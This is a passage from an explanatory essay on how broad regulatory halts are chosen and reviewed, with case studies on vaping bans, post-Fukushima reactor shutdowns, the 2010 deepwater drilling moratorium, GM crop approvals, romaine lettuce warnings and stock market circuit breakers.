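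Wilkins ruled on October 21 that the state had probably acted unlawfully, chiefly because it had skipped the public hearing and small-business impact study that state law requires for a regulation. He didn't lift the ban at once, since nicotine products might still turn out to be harmful. He gave the state a week to reissue it as an emergency regulation if it wanted to keep banning nicotine products. The THC part of the ban stayed in force. An appeals judge turned down requests from both sides, according to GBH's *Vape sales ban in limbo after appeals court ruling* (2019). The state reissued the ban on time, and on October 30 the court refused the plaintiffs' renewed request for an injunction.

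The state's highest court then agreed to hear the appeals in December (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, *Vapor Technology Association & others vs. The Governor & another*, 2019). But officials ended the ban on December 11, two weeks before it was due to expire. New England Public Media (2019) reported that they still didn't know what was causing some of the illnesses. By then the legislature had passed a permanent law on vaping and tobacco.

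The new law limited flavored vaping products to smoking bars and later added a 75% tax on the wholesale price of nicotine vaping products, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *2019 Tobacco Control Law*. Flavors had much more to do with teenage vaping than with the lung injuries, so the emergency led to lasting rules for a largely different problem. The cannabis regulator addressed the injuries more directly by allowing companies to sell newly made THC products once laboratories had tested them for vitamin E acetate and other contaminants.

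### Where the customers went

Some customers drove to another state to buy vaping products. *Cross-state border nicotine vaping products purchase* (Cheng, Liber and Levy, 2024) uses weekly scanner data from shops in neighboring states to compare counties on the border with counties farther away. After the Massachusetts ban, sales in the border counties rose relative to the others by 56% for tobacco-flavored products, 51% for mint and menthol, and 79% for other flavors.

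These large increases don't show what share of Massachusetts customers crossed the border, because that depends on how much the border shops sold before. The study also found a 45% increase in tobacco-flavored sales around Rhode Island, which had banned only other flavors. The ban in neighboring Massachusetts may have caused part of that increase, so the estimates for the two states are hard to separate.

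Other people apparently went back to smoking. *The Impact of Banning Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems on Combustible Cigarette Sales* (2022) compared cigarette sales in Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Washington with sales in states that had no ban. Cigarette sales in Massachusetts were 7.5% higher than expected from the comparison. Banning only flavored products had a smaller and less certain effect, an increase of 4.6%.

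Fear of vaping could also have sent people back to cigarettes. Kenkel, Lovenheim and colleagues (2022) found in surveys that the outbreak made the public see e-cigarettes as much more dangerous. But that fear was national, and the cigarette study found no significant increase in states that had announced bans and then dropped them. This makes it more likely that the Massachusetts ban itself was responsible. Requests for the state's free nicotine patches also went up, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Mass. ban on vaping products yields unexpected results*, so some people may have quit instead.

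The most worrying switch would have been to illegal THC cartridges. The cannabis regulator cited surveys suggesting that this had happened, but scanner data don't cover illegal sales. It is also hard to tell whether the ban prevented injuries, because emergency visits peaked nationwide in September and then fell, even though most states had no ban.

### Nuclear reactors after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power to the reactor cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's east coast, and three reactor cores melted. Germany and Japan both responded by taking reactors out of service, but in very different ways.

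Within days, the German government announced a three-month moratorium. The government took the seven oldest of the country's 17 reactors offline. An eighth, Krümmel, had already stopped because of technical faults and stayed shut. The government used the three months for a safety review.

A reactor's age was a poor indicator of its vulnerability to the kind of disaster that struck Fukushima. No German reactor faced a tsunami like the one in Japan, and in May the country's Reactor Safety Commission found that German plants had better protection against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima Daiichi. Some of the older reactors did have weaker protection against an aircraft crash, which was a real concern but not one that Fukushima had revealed.

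None of the eight reactors restarted. That summer parliament withdrew their permission to operate and set closing dates for the other nine, the last three of which shut in April 2023. The moratorium's own review had given little technical reason for the closures, and the explanation is mostly political. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident, against strong opposition. After Fukushima she returned to a phase-out that much of the public already wanted. A court later ruled that the moratorium order against one plant, Biblis, had been unlawful, but by then the new law had closed it permanently.

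Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, and no single order shut them all. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months. After the accident, the government required new safety assessments, and local leaders, whose consent operators customarily seek, were reluctant to let reactors restart. The reactors shut down one after another until the last one stopped in May 2012. Two reactors at Ohi, in western Japan, ran again for just over a year to prevent power shortages. From September 2013 to August 2015, Japan had no nuclear power.

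A wide halt made more sense in Japan than in Germany. Japan's reactors stand on the coast of an earthquake-prone country, and the same regulators had let their operators underestimate the danger. Even reactors with different designs therefore shared a source of risk, though the danger varied from site to site. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicenter of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi but shut down safely, largely because it stood on higher ground.

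A new Japanese regulator issued stricter standards in July 2013 and began to review reactors individually. Operators had to reassess the risk from earthquakes and tsunamis and install more backup power. Each reactor now had its own condition for ending the halt, but the reviews took years, and some reactors then had to wait for local consent or for a lawsuit to end. By the end of 2024, 14 reactors had restarted. Another 21 had closed permanently, including all ten at the two Fukushima plants.

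### Prices, pollution and deaths

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) used hourly data and a machine-learning model to estimate how Germany's power plants would have run if its nuclear reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output. They put the cost of the phase-out at €3–8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

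Jarvis and his co-authors estimated those deaths from the extra pollution and from earlier research on how pollution affects mortality. Their estimate covers both the three-month moratorium and the phase-out that followed. Still, the costs were so large that the closures would have been worthwhile on safety grounds only if the risk of a nuclear accident were far higher than most estimates.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan halted nuclear power production. Power companies had to import more fuel, and they passed the cost on to customers. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) compared regions that had relied on nuclear power to different degrees. Electricity prices rose most in the regions that had relied on it most, in some by as much as 38%. People used less electricity, including for heating, and more of them died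 in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities, which held about 28% of Japan's population, and concluded that higher prices had killed more people than the accident had.

*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found a similar effect in summer. The government had asked people to save electricity because of the shortage, with higher targets in some regions than in others. Deaths on very hot days increased more where the targets were higher, mainly because people used less air conditioning.

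Adding the results of the two Japanese studies together would be a mistake. Regions that lost the most nuclear power often had both the largest price increases and the strictest targets, so each study's estimate may include some of the effect measured in the other. The government could have prevented some of the deaths despite the shutdown by subsidizing heating for people who couldn't afford it and telling elderly people to keep their air conditioning on.

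## What do courts require of a broad halt?

A halt on a whole industry stops firms that have done nothing wrong, and some of them sue. Courts mostly let officials decide how much danger is too much. They examine whether the officials' reasons justify the scope of the halt, and sometimes whether the government owes anyone compensation.

### Deepwater drilling, 2010

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP off the coast of Louisiana, exploded and later sank. Eleven workers died, and oil poured from the Macondo well until July 15. The rig's blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades that should seal a well if oil and gas surge up out of control, had apparently failed.

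President Obama gave Ken Salazar, the secretary of the interior, 30 days to recommend new safety measures. Salazar delivered his report on May 27. The next day he suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells in the Gulf of Mexico and the Pacific for six months, which stopped 33 rigs that already had permits. The Department of the Interior's notice to companies, *Moratorium NTL*, defined deepwater as deeper than 500 feet. Wells already producing oil could continue, and companies could still drill in shallower water under tighter safety rules, which the department announced in *Interior Issues Directive to Guide Implementation of Stronger Safety Requirements* (2010).

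The law on offshore drilling let Salazar suspend work that threatened "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm" to life, property or the environment. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for deepwater rigs, sued on June 7, and other service companies joined the suit.

### Why the judge blocked the first order

On June 22, 2010, Judge Martin Feldman of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. He applied the usual American test for agency decisions, under which a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The agency must examine the relevant evidence and explain how the facts led to its choice, but the judge can't substitute his own. Because this was a preliminary injunction, Feldman had to find only that the companies were likely to win and that they met some tests about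 who would be harmed in the meantime.

He could find no explanation for the 500-foot line. Salazar's safety report discussed the extra risks of drilling below 1,000 feet but never mentioned 500 feet. The draft that outside experts reviewed had proposed halting only exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. The final summary gave the impression that the experts had endorsed its recommendations. Eight of them then said publicly that they disagreed with a blanket six-month moratorium.

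The government chose 500 feet because beyond about that depth a rig has to float, while shallow-water rigs have their blowout preventers at the surface, where crews can reach them. It also submitted tests in which the blades that cut through the drill pipe failed on three of six rigs in one study and on 7.5% of 214 pipe samples in another. Feldman said it was "incomprehensible" how these results showed a problem at 500 feet.

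He also objected that the department had inferred from one rig's failure that every rig was dangerous. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. Most of the halted rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion, and the safety report had not analyzed the hazards they posed. There was also no sign that Salazar had considered the obvious milder measure of suspending each rig only until it met the new safety rules.

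David Guest, a lawyer for an environmental group, used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, he argued that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why. The comparison works only as far as the machines are alike, and deepwater rigs vary more than 747s, which all share an approved design. But the rigs did have similar blowout preventers, so one failure was some evidence about the others, and Feldman gave this too little weight. Feldman was more convincing about the missing explanation, because a court judges an agency on the reasons it had when it acted, and the agency's lawyers can't supply better ones later.

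### The second order

The department appealed and asked a higher court to suspend the injunction in the meantime. On July 8 that court refused, because there was no sign that companies were about to resume drilling. Four days later Salazar replaced the moratorium with a new one that would last until November 30, set out in the Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010). The new moratorium covered wells drilled with a blowout preventer on the seabed, or with one at the surface of a floating rig or platform.

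The scope had hardly changed. Salazar described the 500-foot line as a "shorthand proxy" for this equipment. But the new definition named the suspected hazard, and he now explained it in a July memorandum of more than 20 pages, up from one page in May.

He pointed out that only a few companies made blowout preventers, largely from standardized components. New tests had also found problems with the preventers on the relief wells that BP was drilling to stop the leak. He conceded that 27 of 29 rigs inspected after the accident had no violations, but the Deepwater Horizon had also passed its last inspections.

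Salazar's other two reasons applied even if the rigs shared no fault. BP had been trying to stop the leak for more than 80 days with help from other oil companies, and the industry had no reliable way to do it. The cleanup was also using the ships and equipment that a second spill would require. BP had projected in March that it could skim 491,721 barrels a day, but by early July it was averaging fewer than 900. A rig with a perfect record would have relied on the same equipment in an accident, so this was a better argument for halting the whole industry than anything in the May order.

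Salazar also considered alternatives. He rejected a proposal from the industry to allow wells that the industry judged lower-risk. He was more sympathetic to a halt with criteria that would let some operators resume early, but thought he didn't yet know enough to write the criteria.

Many courts outside the United States, including the EU's, would judge a broad halt by whether it is proportionate. They ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would do so equally well, and whether the burden is excessive for the benefit. American courts usually demand less of an agency. It has to consider the obvious alternatives and give sensible reasons for rejecting them, but it doesn't have to choose the mildest measure that would work.

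No court decided whether the July order passed even the American test. Feldman later held the department in contempt for reimposing the halt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2012 because his injunction had not forbidden a new order.

Salazar lifted the suspension on October 12, seven weeks early. In the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, he cited new rules on well design and blowout preventers, and major oil companies' promise to spend $1 billion on a system for containing blowouts. BP's well had been permanently sealed by then, so more cleanup equipment was available.

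Each operator had to comply with the new rules before drilling, and its chief executive had to certify that it had done so. The operator also needed enforceable commitments that containment equipment would be available promptly. These terms look much like the milder measure Feldman had described in June, although many of the rules didn't exist then. The department didn't approve the first new well of this kind until late February 2011.

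### What the drilling halt cost

In September 2010 a group of US government agencies published *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium*. They expected the Gulf Coast to lose up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs because of the halt, most of which would return. The American Petroleum Institute (API), which represents the oil industry, promoted a much higher estimate by the economist Joseph Mason. According to API's *New Study* (2010), the region would lose more than 19,500 jobs and $5 billion in economic activity.

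The government's estimate of job losses would have been almost the same as Mason's without one adjustment. The agencies estimated that spending on drilling would fall by $1.8 billion, or nearly 20,000 jobs at about $92,000 per job. They then assumed that the real effect would be only 40–60% as large, because firms were less likely to dismiss workers during a temporary halt and BP was spending heavily on the cleanup. Knowledge Problem's post *Estimating Job Losses Due to the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* argues that the agencies reached the lower figure mainly by assumption.

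The assumption did have some support. In September, 41 of the 46 deepwater rigs were still in the Gulf, and the agencies estimated that the number of rig workers had fallen by only about 2,000, from 9,700. Across Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, 820 people were claiming unemployment benefits because of the moratorium. That count leaves out self-employed people, who couldn't claim, and the cleanup may have hidden other losses by creating temporary work. The agencies expected small suppliers to suffer most, since they had less money to keep idle staff.

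The agencies also forecast that the halt would reduce oil production by about 31,000 barrels a day in late 2010 and 82,000 in 2011. Companies could still extract this oil later, and the amounts were too small to noticeably affect oil prices.

### Europe's undeclared moratorium

Salazar's first order gave few reasons, but a court could still examine it. The EU never formally adopted its moratorium on genetically modified (GM) crops. Companies needed EU approval to sell a new GM crop, and for several years no application was approved. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. According to a fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), more than 25 products were held up, some since 1998.

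The WTO's agreement on health measures lets each country choose how much protection it wants, but the country must base its restrictions on a scientific assessment of the risk and complete its approval procedures "without undue delay". A WTO panel applied these rules in *European Communities* (2006).

The panel found that a general moratorium had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003. Five member states, the European Commission, or both had kept it going by blocking approvals or failing to complete them. According to a summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental agreements, the panel considered the moratorium a decision about procedure, not a health measure in itself. The EU therefore didn't need a risk assessment to justify it. Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* explains that the EU lost because the moratorium had caused undue delay.

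The panel also examined each application and found undue delay for 24 of 27 products. This made it harder to blame the delays on a few difficult cases.

The national bans failed for a different reason. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had each banned one or more products that the EU had already approved. WTO rules allow provisional bans when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, but the panel found that there was enough evidence to assess the risk of these products. None of the bans rested on a proper risk assessment, according to the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006), so all of them broke the rules. They covered far fewer products and much less territory than the general moratorium, but a narrow halt still needs evidence that the particular product is dangerous.

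The panel didn't decide whether GM crops are safe, whether they are "like" conventional crops, or whether the EU was right to require approval product by product. The Global Farmer Network, a farmers' group that favors the crops, acknowledges these limits in *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules-Based System*. The Oakland Institute, on the other side of the debate, stresses in its *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* that nobody had challenged the EU law that allows bans on particular products.

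According to a trade-press report reposted by Our World Is Not for Sale, the panel also declined to settle the legal status of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments can act against a serious risk before the science is certain. The EU could therefore still refuse a crop if it reached a decision and had the evidence to support it, but it was wrong to leave applicants waiting for years without an answer.

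### When the government has to pay

Hornbeck wanted to end the drilling halt, but owners can also accept that a halt is lawful and ask for compensation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. This covers land that it seizes or occupies, even temporarily. In *Lucas* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a permanent ban on all economic use of a piece of land also requires payment.

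Ten years later, the US Supreme Court considered temporary bans in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, was losing its clarity because building around it increased the nutrients that rain washed into the water, feeding algae. A regional agency stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land for 32 months, from 1981 to 1984, while it wrote a new plan. The plaintiffs included about 400 owners of vacant lots.

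The justices ruled six to three that a temporary ban on all use of a piece of land doesn't automatically require compensation. The land recovers its value when the ban ends, and requiring compensation for every delay would make governments pay for the ordinary wait for a building permit. That expense might lead officials to rush their plans or give up moratoria. Without moratoria, landowners would have a reason to build before any plan took effect.

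Whether a particular halt requires compensation depends on its length, the owner's financial loss, and what the owner could reasonably have expected. The Tahoe owners did not pursue an argument based on these factors on appeal. It would have been difficult for them because the trial court had found that people there waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building a house.

Justice Stevens accepted, for the majority, that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", but he set no limit. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected in his dissent that the owners had been unable to build for almost six years, because a court order and then a revised plan continued to block them after the moratoria. The supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years. The majority's approach has a serious weakness, since a government can call almost any ban temporary.

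*Tahoe-Sierra* is about land, and owners of other property may have weaker claims. The majority cited an earlier decision that a ban on selling eagle feathers was not a taking, because the owners could still use the feathers in other ways. A company like Hornbeck would probably also have struggled to prove a taking, since it had lost customers but could still use its ships.

### Agencies and legislatures

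The 500-foot line would probably have survived if Congress had written it into a law. The Administrative Procedure Act, which Feldman enforced, requires federal agencies to explain their decisions but doesn't apply to Congress. When someone challenges an ordinary economic law under the Constitution, courts generally ask only whether lawmakers could have had a rational reason for it. Lawmakers don't have to state the reason or produce evidence, and they can use a round number.

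The Supreme Court also deferred to lawmakers in *Tahoe-Sierra*. California and Nevada had declared in their agreement on Lake Tahoe that a temporary halt to development was necessary, and Congress had approved the agreement. The majority treated that declaration as evidence of the need for a halt. It also thought that state legislatures should set any general time limit on moratoria.

A law can therefore sometimes keep a halt in place even if a court rejects the agency's order, as happened with Germany's Biblis nuclear plant. But a legislature can choose poorly what to halt, and nobody within the country can make it justify the choice. WTO rules still constrain it, because they apply to a country's laws as much as to its officials' decisions.

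### Emergencies

Some critics thought Feldman had asked too much of an agency in the middle of a disaster. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) objected that he had ignored both the emergency and Congress's intent that drilling stop when the environment was in danger. Oil was still flowing, and nobody could examine the failed blowout preventer because it was still on the seabed. If officials have to wait until they can defend every detail of a halt, a second accident may happen first.

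An agency can give reasons quickly without proving the cause. Courts will uphold an imperfectly explained decision if they can follow the agency's reasoning. The FAA gave reasons for grounding the 737 MAX while the cause of the crashes was still uncertain. Salazar could have written in May, without the results of an investigation, that rigs in more than 500 feet of water float and depend on similar blowout preventers, and that there was no equipment to spare for another spill. Feldman went too far when he criticized the department for stopping every rig before anyone fully knew why one had failed, because that is when a temporary halt is most useful.

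Judicial review also usually comes after a halt has begun. The first drilling order was in force for more than three weeks before Feldman blocked it, and Salazar replaced it 20 days later. The 20 days without a halt seem to have done no harm, because companies were not ready to resume drilling. In an industry that could restart overnight, that might be long enough for another accident. A judge can reduce that risk by briefly leaving the halt in place while officials correct it. The Massachusetts court did this with the ban on nicotine vaping products, but Feldman refused to delay his injunction.

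## What should decide how wide a halt is?

Courts make officials explain the scope of a halt but mostly let them choose it. Officials often have to choose before anyone knows why a product has harmed people. They can halt that product alone or include others that might have the same fault.

### The criteria

The width of a halt should depend first on how likely other products are to share the cause of the problem, because if they don't, there is usually no reason to stop them. A common part, ingredient or piece of software makes a shared cause more likely, and a long safe record makes it less likely, as it did for the older Boeing 737s that kept flying in 2024.

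The more severe the harm, the lower the probability of a shared fault needs to be to justify a wider halt. A 5% chance might justify halting a second product if the fault kills people, but not if it causes a rash. Officials also need to know whether the harm is reversible, since that determines whether they can correct a mistake. A patient can stop taking a pill, but can't undo a gene therapy given in a single infusion.

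Officials can limit a halt to the affected products only if they can identify them. Otherwise, they have to halt everything that looks the same, even when they are confident that the fault lies with a few suppliers.

People lose less from a halt when good substitutes are available. However, sister products are often substitutes for each other, as the NSAID painkillers were, so each halt increases what people would lose from the next one.

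If users would otherwise switch to a sister product with the same fault, that is a reason to widen a halt. But the halt should perhaps stay narrow if they would switch to something worse outside the product class, as some people in Massachusetts apparently did during the vaping ban.

Other losses to users, workers and firms can grow faster than the length of the halt, since a small shop may survive a week without sales but not four months. A halt that is too wide may therefore do little damage if officials narrow it quickly.

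A halt also has to be enforceable, or only the careful firms will stop. Wide halts are sometimes easier to enforce. An inspector can check a ban on all vaping products by looking at a shelf, but would need a laboratory to check a ban on one additive. But a wide ban also gives more people a reason to evade it.

Finally, officials should ask whether the fault can be fixed. If it can, as with the MD-11's bearing, they can lift the halt for each owner who makes the repair, which gives owners a reason to make it quickly. Phenformin couldn't be fixed because the drug itself was the hazard. In such cases, officials can end a temporary halt only by accepting the risk, limiting who is exposed to it or making the halt permanent.

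A narrow halt is especially easy to end when the fault can be removed. There is usually one fault, one firm that knows the design and one repair to test. In a class-wide halt, each firm may need a different repair, and the regulator has to review them all. Officials can release products one at a time, as Japan does with its reactors, but firms may then wait years for a review. If officials set a single condition for everyone, the first firm to fix its product has to wait for the others.

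### A simple rule

The rule below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It combines several of these criteria to decide whether to extend a halt to one sister product:

- q is the probability that the sister product shares the fault.
- h is the harm it does each month if it does share the fault.
- b is the benefit that people lose each month if officials stop it.
- d is the monthly harm from displacement if officials stop it.

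Officials should widen the halt when q × h is greater than b + d, meaning the harm they can expect to prevent exceeds the harm they can expect to cause. All the quantities except q have to be in the same unit, such as money or years of healthy life. Choosing the unit is contentious because someone has to decide how much lost income is as bad as a death.

Suppose h is 200, b is 20 and d is 10. The loss from stopping the sister product is b + d = 30 a month, which is 15% of h. Officials should therefore widen the halt if they think the probability of a shared fault is above 15%.

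Suppose also that officials start with a 5% probability that the two products share a fault, so they halt only the first. Then the sister product, made by another firm, has a similar incident. Officials estimate that the chance of this within a month was 0.5 if the products share a fault and 0.05 if they don't, so the incident was ten times as likely with a shared fault.

In 1,000 situations like this one, the products would share a fault in 50, and half of those, or 25, would produce a second incident. The other 950 would have no shared fault, but 5% of them, or 47.5, would produce a second incident by coincidence. Of the 72.5 situations with a second incident, 25 involve a shared fault, so q has risen to about 34%.

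| q | Expected harm prevented | Cost of widening | Widen? | Monthly value of a conclusive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 30 | No | 8.5 |
| 15% | 30 | 30 | Break-even | 25.5 |
| 34% | 69 | 30 | Yes | 20 |

When the sister product has a 34% chance of being unsafe, officials who follow the rule will halt a safe product about two times in three. Halting is still the right decision in such cases, even when it turns out to have been unnecessary.

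The second incident has to be good evidence of a shared cause, though. After the first one, doctors and journalists start looking for others and may find cases they would once have missed or blamed on something else. If a second incident is only three times as likely with a shared cause as without one, q rises to just 14%, which is too low to justify widening the halt under the rule.

### Waiting for evidence

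Officials can also wait for an investigation before they widen a halt. The last column of the table estimates the value, for each month afterwards, of knowing for certain whether the sister product shares the fault. An investigation is useful at a 5% chance of a shared fault because it might reveal a fault in a product that officials would otherwise leave on sale, and at 34% because it might clear a product that they would otherwise halt. It is most valuable at the threshold, where the case for halting the product is as strong as the case for leaving it on sale.

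Waiting also has a cost, because at 34% each month without a wider halt costs 39 more on average than a month with one. It could make sense to wait a few days for a laboratory result, which would cost about 5, but not six months for a large study, which would cost 234. Officials who want the study should usually widen the halt while it runs.

Some evidence comes only from use. If the sister product stays on sale for a month with no incident, the same arithmetic lowers q from 5% to about 3%. If officials have halted it, a month without incidents is no evidence. A halt can also jeopardize the research that would have settled the question, as the suspension of the vaccine Ixchiq did. That is a reason to allow careful studies with informed volunteers during a halt, but a poor reason to leave a suspect product on general sale.

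### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that harm builds up month by month until officials stop it, but some harms, such as the extinction of a species, happen once and last forever. Officials could count the whole permanent loss in h, but if h were 200,000, the threshold for q would be 0.015%, and nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably. It may be better to give extra weight to keeping options open, since officials can lift a halt later but can't bring back a species. But halts can also do permanent harm, such as the deaths that followed Japan's reactor shutdown.

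The probabilities are often unknown, even when the harm is ordinary. In the example, the second incident justifies a wider halt if officials' initial estimate of q was above about 1.7%, but few people could say whether their own was 1% or 3%. Working backwards can help, because officials who can't estimate q may still be able to agree that it is well above or well below 15%.

The rule doesn't work for hazards that come from an industry's total activity. Lake Tahoe would have lost clarity even if every house near it had been soundly built, because the damage came from all the houses together. In such cases no product has a fault, so there is no q to estimate. Halting one firm may achieve little if its competitors expand to take its place, as a rival whaling fleet could. Officials have to compare the total harm with the total benefit, and a limit on the whole industry, such as a catch quota,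 may work better than a halt.

### The precautionary principle

When probabilities are unknown, regulators can decide in advance which way to err. The precautionary principle is one such rule, and its best-known statement is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The declaration says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm.

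This claim is modest because it still allows officials to consider the cost, as the rule above does when it widens a halt at 34%. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so a halt would cover every sister product until its maker had shown that it didn't share the fault.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle can't guide a decision, because precautions carry risks too. It would forbid Japan to run its reactors, since they might melt down, and also to close them, since people might die without affordable heating. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* is an earlier version of the study that estimated those deaths.

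Defenders reply that the principle corrects a bias. There is often little evidence of harm from a new product because nobody has looked for it, and the firm best placed to look may profit by delaying. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a strong version, in which decision-makers avoid the worst outcome, but only when they have no reliable probabilities, that outcome is unacceptable, and they would give up little they care about by avoiding it.

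The third condition excludes most wide halts, because patients, passengers and workers care about what they lose. The 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Nobody could estimate the chance of an epidemic, and scientists gave up only some experiments for several months. For most other halts, the weak version is right but adds little to an ordinary comparison of risks, and the strong version ignores the risks of the halt itself.

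### Romaine lettuce, 2018

The US warning against romaine lettuce shows how much the width of a halt depends on being able to identify the affected products. In the fall of 2018, people in the United States and Canada fell ill with *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain that causes severe diarrhea and sometimes kidney failure. By November 20, 32 US cases were known, according to the CDC's *2018 E. coli Outbreak Linked to Romaine Lettuce B* (2018). Eleven of the 14 patients interviewed (79%) had eaten romaine in the week before they fell ill, compared with 47% of healthy people in a survey. Genetic sequencing showed that the patients' bacteria were closely related, which suggested a common source.

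Officials therefore had good evidence of a shared cause, but they couldn't trace it to a common grower, supplier, distributor or brand. On November 20, two days before Thanksgiving, they told Americans not to eat any romaine, and the FDA asked companies to stop selling it. The FDA's *Investigation Summary* (2019) explains that the available records didn't establish exactly where and when farms had harvested the lettuce. The request would last until the agency found and dealt with the specific source or determined that the outbreak was over.

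Investigators then worked back from six places that had served or sold suspect lettuce, through 14 distributors, to 17 farms. As they learned more, the warning narrowed:

| Date | Known US cases | Romaine covered by the warning |
|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2018 | 32 | All |
| November 26 | 43 | California's central coastal growing regions |
| December 6 | 52 | Six California counties |
| December 13 | 59 | Three California counties |
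| January 9, 2019 | 62 | None, as the outbreak was over |

The warning had no legal force, but it worked much like a halt. Spalding, Goodhue and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Economic damages of food-safety incidents in complex markets* that retail sales of romaine fell by as much as 97% in the first full week. Sales of romaine hearts stayed below normal for 11 weeks after the warning ended. The industry lost about $70 million, mostly at processing companies. The total loss, including losses to consumers and suppliers, was between $275 million and $343 million.

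Most of the loss came in the first weeks, when shops were removing romaine no matter where it was grown. Investigators found the outbreak strain in a reservoir on a farm in Santa Barbara County, which has less than 8% of California's lettuce acreage. Spalding and colleagues argue that a warning limited to that county would have kept much of the romaine on sale. But that warning might have been too narrow, because some of the suspect lettuce was traced to other farms that didn't use the reservoir, and the FDA never found out how that lettuce could have become contaminated.

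The warning probably cost more than the illness it prevented. *Tracing Produce from Farm to Retail and Food Safety in the U.S*, a modeling study, uses an average cost of $8,500 per foodborne illness. At that figure, the warning would have had to prevent more than 30,000 illnesses to make up for the loss. This strain is much more dangerous than the average foodborne germ, but even at ten times the cost per illness, the warning would have had to prevent more than 3,000 illnesses, and the outbreak had 62 reported cases. The comparison is rough because many cases go unreported and some shoppers would have avoided romaine anyway after hearing of the outbreak. Officials couldn't know how large the outbreak would become, and another one linked to romaine had killed five people that spring. A few days of warning against all romaine was a reasonable precaution, but better records could have made it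 unnecessary.

The warning was also slightly too narrow, because officials defined it by the type of lettuce when the most likely source of the hazard was the water. In December the Santa Barbara farm recalled red leaf lettuce, green leaf lettuce and cauliflower because water from the same reservoir might have contaminated them. Someone who switched from romaine to another vegetable from that farm might not have been any safer.

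After the outbreak, the industry agreed to voluntarily label romaine with where and when it was harvested. In another outbreak a year later, the FDA warned only against romaine from the Salinas growing region of California, which shoppers could identify from the label. The region was large, but romaine from the rest of the country could stay on sale from the start. The modeling study estimates the benefit of traceable lettuce at $48 million to $139 million a year, depending on how long the lettuce keeps.

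### Halts with rules set in advance

Food officials have to choose the scope of a warning during an outbreak. US stock exchanges set the scope of trading halts in advance, with one rule for a single company's shares and another for the whole market.

*Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, describes halts for a single share and for the whole market. Each share has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band can be as narrow as 5% in either direction. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

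The market-wide halts, or circuit breakers, depend on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. If it falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading in shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes.

These trading halts end after a set time, so nobody has to find or fix a fault before trading resumes. A time limit suits their purpose, which is to let investors gather information and decide what shares are worth. A market-wide halt makes sense when frightened investors are selling everything at once and may run out of buyers. The danger comes from the combined selling, since each sale is harmless by itself.

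Stock exchanges took several attempts to set the triggers for market-wide halts. They introduced these halts after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, describes what followed. The original triggers were fixed numbers of points, which became smaller percentages as share prices rose. In October 1997, the first halt began after a fall of only 4.5%, and the second closed the market at about 7%. SEC staff concluded that the triggers were far too low, and the exchanges raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%.

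Those market-wide triggers turned out to be too high. In the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes, without reaching a trigger. Most shares stayed within 10% of their earlier price, but some traded for as little as a penny. A market-wide rule was poorly suited to a problem that was much worse in some shares than in others. Regulators responded by adding the pauses for single shares and lowering the market-wide triggers to their present levels.

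### Do triggers speed up selling?

A rule known in advance also lets people act before it applies. Investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell first, which pushes the price toward the trigger and makes others hurry too. Economists call this the magnet effect.

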